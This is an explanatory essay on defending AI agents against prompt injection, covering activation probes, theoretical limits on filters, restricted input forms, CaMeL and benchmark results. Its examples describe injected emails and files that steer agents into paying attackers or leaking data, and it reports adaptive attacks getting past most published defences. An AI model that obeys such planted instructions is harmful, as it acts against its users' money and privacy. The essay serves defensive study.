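A probe is so cheap that a developer can run it on every input and save the expensive judge for doubtful cases. In this arrangement, called a cascade, the probe has two thresholds. Inputs that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one set off an alarm, and a judge decides the rest. Kramár and colleagues report that a probe that sent 8 percent of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or the judge alone. A cascade of this kind cost about one-fiftieth as much as using the judge for everything. The error rates are highly uncertain, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since used this work to deploy probes against misuse in Gemini products.

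Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* use a similar design and add about 1 percent to the cost of running the model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the final score weights the probe's and classifier's scores almost equally. In a month-long trial on real traffic, in which the system blocked nothing, the probe sent 5.5 percent of all exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent.

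The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability. But these results are for questions about weapons, and they provide little evidence about planted instructions, which may involve something as ordinary as a payment. The researchers also cut the inputs to 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other classifiers.

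### Who has access to the activations

A model's activations are available only to whoever runs it. A company that hosts an open model can train a probe for it, but a developer who uses Claude or Gemini through an API receives only text and depends on the provider to run one. Access to the model's internals also matters in theory, because one proof about what filters can't do covers only filters that lack this access.

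Developers who rent a model can run a smaller open model beside it and probe that one instead, as Fomin suggests and Zou and colleagues do too. The smaller model can still make a good detector, but it has its own tokenizer, template and context window, and it may miss an instruction that the larger model understands. Fomin also proposes using a probe to develop a text-only filter, which would also be separate from the model it guards.

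A provider could return the score with each response. It already computes the activations, and a single number would not reveal them. The developer would have to trust a probe that nobody outside the company can examine. The score would be most useful if the provider trained the probe on tool outputs as well as users' requests.

A probe's weights apply to the activations of one version of the model, and after an update the same activation values may represent something else. A provider that replaces a model therefore also has to collect new activations and retrain the probe, much as a network operator has to map a host again after an upgrade.

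## Can a filter ever match the model's reading?

A probe shares more of the model's reading than any other filter, yet it still misses injections. Whether a better filter could close the gap depends on what matching means, and the word covers three different claims:

- **Same text:** the filter examines every character that the model receives.
- **Same structure:** the filter derives the same tokens, message boundaries and speakers.
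- **Same effect:** the filter correctly predicts what the text will make the model do.

Giving the filter the same text and structure that the model receives is an engineering problem. Matched preprocessing solves it if the filter's window is long enough for the whole input, or if a length cap keeps text beyond the filter's window from reaching the model. A developer can verify the result by comparing the filter's token sequence with the model's.

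No such comparison exists for the text's effect on the agent. In the earlier example of a supplier whose bank account has changed, the filter and the agent may have the same tokens and attribute them to the same sender. Whether the agent then pays the new account depends on the user's request, what the agent read earlier, its training and chance, because models usually generate text partly at random. Even if the filter correctly predicts the payment, it still has to decide whether the user would want it. The theoretical arguments against filters are about this third kind of matching.

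### A proof about cheap filters

The most precise argument comes from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a powerful model that will produce harmful output for some prompts. Its operator trains a filter by sending the model prompts and observing the results. The filter then has to block the dangerous prompts and let nearly all harmless ones through. The proof rests on four premises:

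- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter has no access to the model's internals.
- Harmless prompts are so varied that nobody could list them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a set amount of computation, which extra processors can't shorten.

Informally, the theorem is that for any varied source of harmless prompts, there are a model and a source of malicious prompts such that the malicious prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish them from the harmless ones.

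Each premise rules out a way for the filter to succeed. The filter could do the same computation as the model if it had as much time, and it might use the model's result if it had access to the internals. If there were only a few harmless prompts, it could block everything else. The puzzles ensure that a fast filter has no shortcut.

Ball and colleagues prove a related result, relevant to normalization, about filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. The result covers only edits mild enough that a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in generated text, survives them. It doesn't cover much heavier edits, such as reducing every email to a few numbers.

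The theorem covers people who ask a model for something harmful, while an agent's filter screens text from third parties. The reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote the text, so it should also apply to any tool whose harmless outputs are as varied as ordinary prompts.

### How well the premises fit real agents

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a "contrived" way. They show that some model defeats every low-compute filter, but not that any model on the market does. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed a theoretical curiosity. Such cases are a warning, but they aren't evidence about language models. Still, a developer who wants a guarantee would have to show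 that the protected model lacks the behaviour in the proof, which testing on a sample of prompts can't do.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a filter will catch every injection, but a filter that catches 70 percent of them is still worth having. When Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) gave filters more computation in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter they tried. This is weak evidence about injections, because the filters screened the models' answers and the researchers identified harm by keywords. Some of the answers still counted as harmful may be harmless text that contains those keywords.

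Partial detection gives less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who tailored attacks to twelve published defences and got past most of them over 90 percent of the time. Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor were among those that failed. The paper also cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, against an adaptive attacker, who succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. These figures measure the model's own resistance, not that of a separate filter. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would have succeeded 99 percent of the time, so some cases resisted repeated attack.

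The theorem does not apply to activation probes, because they use the model's internals and therefore its own computation. This does not prove that probes will succeed, and Fomin's probes still missed many injections from unfamiliar collections. Models that write out their reasoning also do much of their computation after reading the text, so a probe that stops when the reading ends may miss the point at which an injection takes effect.

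A developer could pay for a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask who would then check the filter, and why anyone would keep the untrusted model when the filter could do its work. The second question has an answer for agents, because a filter needs no tools. An injection that fools the filter can cause a wrong verdict but can't send money, so a developer may sensibly trust the same model as a judge but not as an agent. The first question is harder, because an injection can also fool a capable judge, and developers can't tell from its error rate on known attacks how it will respond to new ones.

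The premise about puzzles is an assumption, though cryptographers have studied it since 1996. A large quantum computer could break the original puzzles, but newer ones are based on a problem that may be hard for quantum computers too. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of their result that need weaker assumptions and apply to filters with more computing power than the model. These versions require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key, which is less plausible in most deployments.

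### When a text describes a program

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reach a similar conclusion without cryptography. A text can contain a program, or instructions that amount to one, which a capable model can carry out. To judge such a text by its effect, a filter has to determine what the program does. According to Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine which programs have it in every case.

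Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file. Someone could take any calculation that deletes no files, add a command at the end that deletes one, and submit the result. The program would reach that command only if the calculation finished, so the checker's answer would show whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every calculation, so no such checker can exist.

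Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems. Computers have finite memory and models accept inputs of limited length, so a checker could in principle work through every possibility. In practice there are far too many to check, and antivirus companies still struggle to predict what a suspicious program will do. The argument also has little bearing on ordinary prose. An email about a late delivery contains no program, and a developer whose agent never needs code from strangers can block any email containing code.

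*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes a newer proof by Agarwal, which concerns the model itself. Checking whether an AI system has a given alignment property on all its inputs is undecidable for systems that can run any program. For feed-forward networks, which are simpler, it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

This result limits what anyone can certify in advance. A filter has a smaller task because it judges one text at a time, and an operator can find out what the model does with a particular text by running the model on it. But a proof that the filter will agree with the model on every future text would have to cover all inputs, so the same limit applies.

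None of these theorems rules out a checker that is right every time it answers "safe". A checker can achieve this by answering "safe" only when it can prove that answer and rejecting everything else.

### Rejecting whatever the filter can't read

A filter may not need to match the model's reading if it blocks every message too complex for it to interpret. Language-theoretic security is a similar approach to network protocols. The approach works well for text and structure because software can detect when a document is too long or breaks the rules of its format.

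It works less well for the effect, because the filter has to detect when it has failed to interpret something. A fast filter can't distinguish the theorem's malicious prompts from harmless ones, so even a conservative filter has no basis for rejecting them. The developer would have to restrict the input to what the filter can fully interpret.

An agent could accept only short forms with fixed fields. A meeting request would consist of a sender from the user's 200 contacts, a date within the next year and a time on the hour or half hour. That allows about 3.5 million different messages, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of twenty words, though most are nonsense. The developer wouldn't have to check the 3.5 million messages one by one, because they all have the same structure and none has room for an instruction. The theorem assumes that harmless prompts are varied, which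 isn't true for this agent.

The price becomes clear when the agent has to handle ordinary mail and web pages:

| What arrives | What fits into a form | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| A meeting request | Sender, date, time | "Thursday is fine unless the trains are on strike" |
| An invoice reminder | Invoice number, amount, due date | The explanation of a disputed charge |
| A customer's complaint | Sender, order number | The complaint |
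| A page selling shoes | Price, sizes in stock, average rating | Several reviews that call the shoes too narrow |
| A checkout page | Total, delivery date | A notice that the buyer has to log in first |
| A news article | Outlet, date | The article |

The email agent could still keep a calendar and a list of unpaid bills, but it could no longer summarize a discussion or draft a thoughtful reply. A browsing agent could compare prices but couldn't do research. Most people who write to the user also wouldn't fill in the required forms.

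Glukhov and colleagues propose a less severe version. Their templates for an email assistant include fields for free text, such as the topic of a meeting, but the software stores that text separately and shows the model only the name of the field. The agent can pass the topic on to the user without reading it, but it can't use the topic to decide whether the meeting is worth attending.

An isolated model could fill in the forms from ordinary emails, much as the second model answers questions about hidden text in the web masking system of Nikolić and colleagues. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) takes this approach because some agents have to reason about what outsiders write, as a bug-fixing agent does with bug reports. Restricted data types give the agent part of that information without the injected instructions, though a well-formed invoice can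 still contain a criminal's account number.

Fixed forms are most useful for tools whose outputs are already simple. The password confirmation that PIGuard scored as certain to be an injection is one line of predictable text. A filter that stores the exact line can pass it at once and treat anything else from that tool as suspicious.

### CaMeL

A developer who wants the agent to read free text has to expect that some injections will get past the filter. System-level designs limit what those injections can do. One of the best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, the lead author of AgentDojo, published with other colleagues in 2025. It builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which separates the model that plans from the model that reads. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize the landlord's latest email and send the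 summary to Anna:

1. **Plan.** A "privileged" model reads the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, obtains a summary, looks up Anna's address and sends her the summary.
2. **Isolated reading.** A "quarantined" model reads the email and returns a summary. It can't call any tools.
3. **Labels.** An interpreter, the software that runs the program, attaches a label to each value that records where the value came from and who may read it.
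4. **Policy check.** Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy. A policy might, for instance, allow the agent to send email only to addresses that come from the user or the user's contacts.

If the landlord's email contains an instruction to forward the user's bank statements to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it. That model can't send anything, and the program has no step that fetches bank statements. The protection works even if no one recognizes the instruction or predicts its effect on a model with tools. The policy check is exact, like the output filter that compared responses with a list of secrets.

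### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues give CaMeL's original result on all of AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kinds it was meant to stop succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Garby and colleagues found a much larger drop in completed tasks when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's sixteen banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of the two models they tested when its policy checks were on, compared with 32 and 34 when they were off. Sixteen tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the 18-of-48 result extends about 27 percentage points either way.

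In the same benchmark runs, most of the protection came from the plan alone. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded in only 5 of 622 completed runs. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve. Turning the checks on reduced successful attacks to 0 of 588 completed runs but nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

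Banking results suffer because some tasks require the agent to read a file and make a payment based on its contents. The account number then comes from an untrusted source, so the policy forbids the payment. Garby and colleagues built their own agent, Randori, which lets the planning model approve such a use of data before it has seen any outside content. With two of three models, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs, and attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attempts across all three.

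A plan written in advance is a bigger problem when the agent has to discover the next step as it goes. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. Their own 60 shopping, software and everyday tasks all require it, and each includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before checkout. The table gives their results with GPT-4o, an older model, as the agent.

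| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | 21% | 27% |
| PIGuard | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| ProtectAI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 27% | 1% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. DRIFT, which also plans in advance but can revise its plan after a check, kept about half of the undefended agent's performance. The filters did no better overall. PIGuard and ProtectAI blocked nearly all useful work, probably because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Prompt Guard 2 didn't measurably reduce the agent's performance when there was no attack. But under attack, it discarded whole tool outputs that the agent needed, and more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded.

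The test put cautious designs at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation. An assistant that can ask before an unexpected step would presumably complete more of these tasks. Still, the score of zero shows that a fixed plan doesn't suit open-ended work.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar difficulty, since they normally look at the screen before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes a program in advance, with branches for the situations it expects. This design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. Injected text can't add a branch, but a deceptive screen can make the agent take the wrong one.

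### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL protects the agent's actions but isn't designed to protect the content of the text the agent writes. In the landlord example, an injection can't change who receives the summary, but it can change what Anna reads in it about the rent. A filter in front of the quarantined model is therefore still useful, though it has the same detection limits as any other filter.

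Some users also ask the agent to follow a document's instructions. In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to pay whatever a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues note that this case is outside CaMeL's stated scope, since the agent is doing what the user asked. The labels correctly record that the payment details came from the file, but they can't show whether those details are genuine.

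A common remedy is to ask the user to approve any action that depends on untrusted content. Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who get many such requests stop reading them carefully, and that an attacker can write the text to win approval. CaMeL also trusts what the user types, so its labels may be wrong from the start if the user pastes a stranger's text into the request.

Private data can leak through gaps in the labelling. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step. The loop that retries failed programs runs outside the interpreter, so it can also reveal secrets a little at a time. Their system tracks these cases and comes with computer-checked proofs, but a developer still has to label each data source correctly.

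*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives another computer-checked proof of what a simple restriction can secure. It compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the twin wouldn't also reveal. An assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can pass this test even if an injection triggers the reply, because a genuine request would have obtained the same calendar.

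Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The result holds whatever the text contains, so it doesn't depend on a filter. The proof assumes that each injection triggers only one call and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. It covers leaks of private data, not other harm such as deleting a file.

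An agent that only summarizes email for its user can work under this rule, but one that has to answer the email would lose the ability to send a reply. Dongol points out that an agent forbidden to make any calls would also count as secure, so a developer has to measure completed tasks separately.

Few researchers have tested these designs against attackers who adapt to them. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company that builds on this approach, ran such a test on Progent, a system that checks every tool call against a set of permissions. Progent cut the average success rate of a standard attack from 26 to 4 percent, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 3 percent of the time. The share of tasks completed under the standard attack also fell, from 45 to 27 percent. The researchers tested only one small model with one handwritten tailored attack, and they caution that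 the 3 percent figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.
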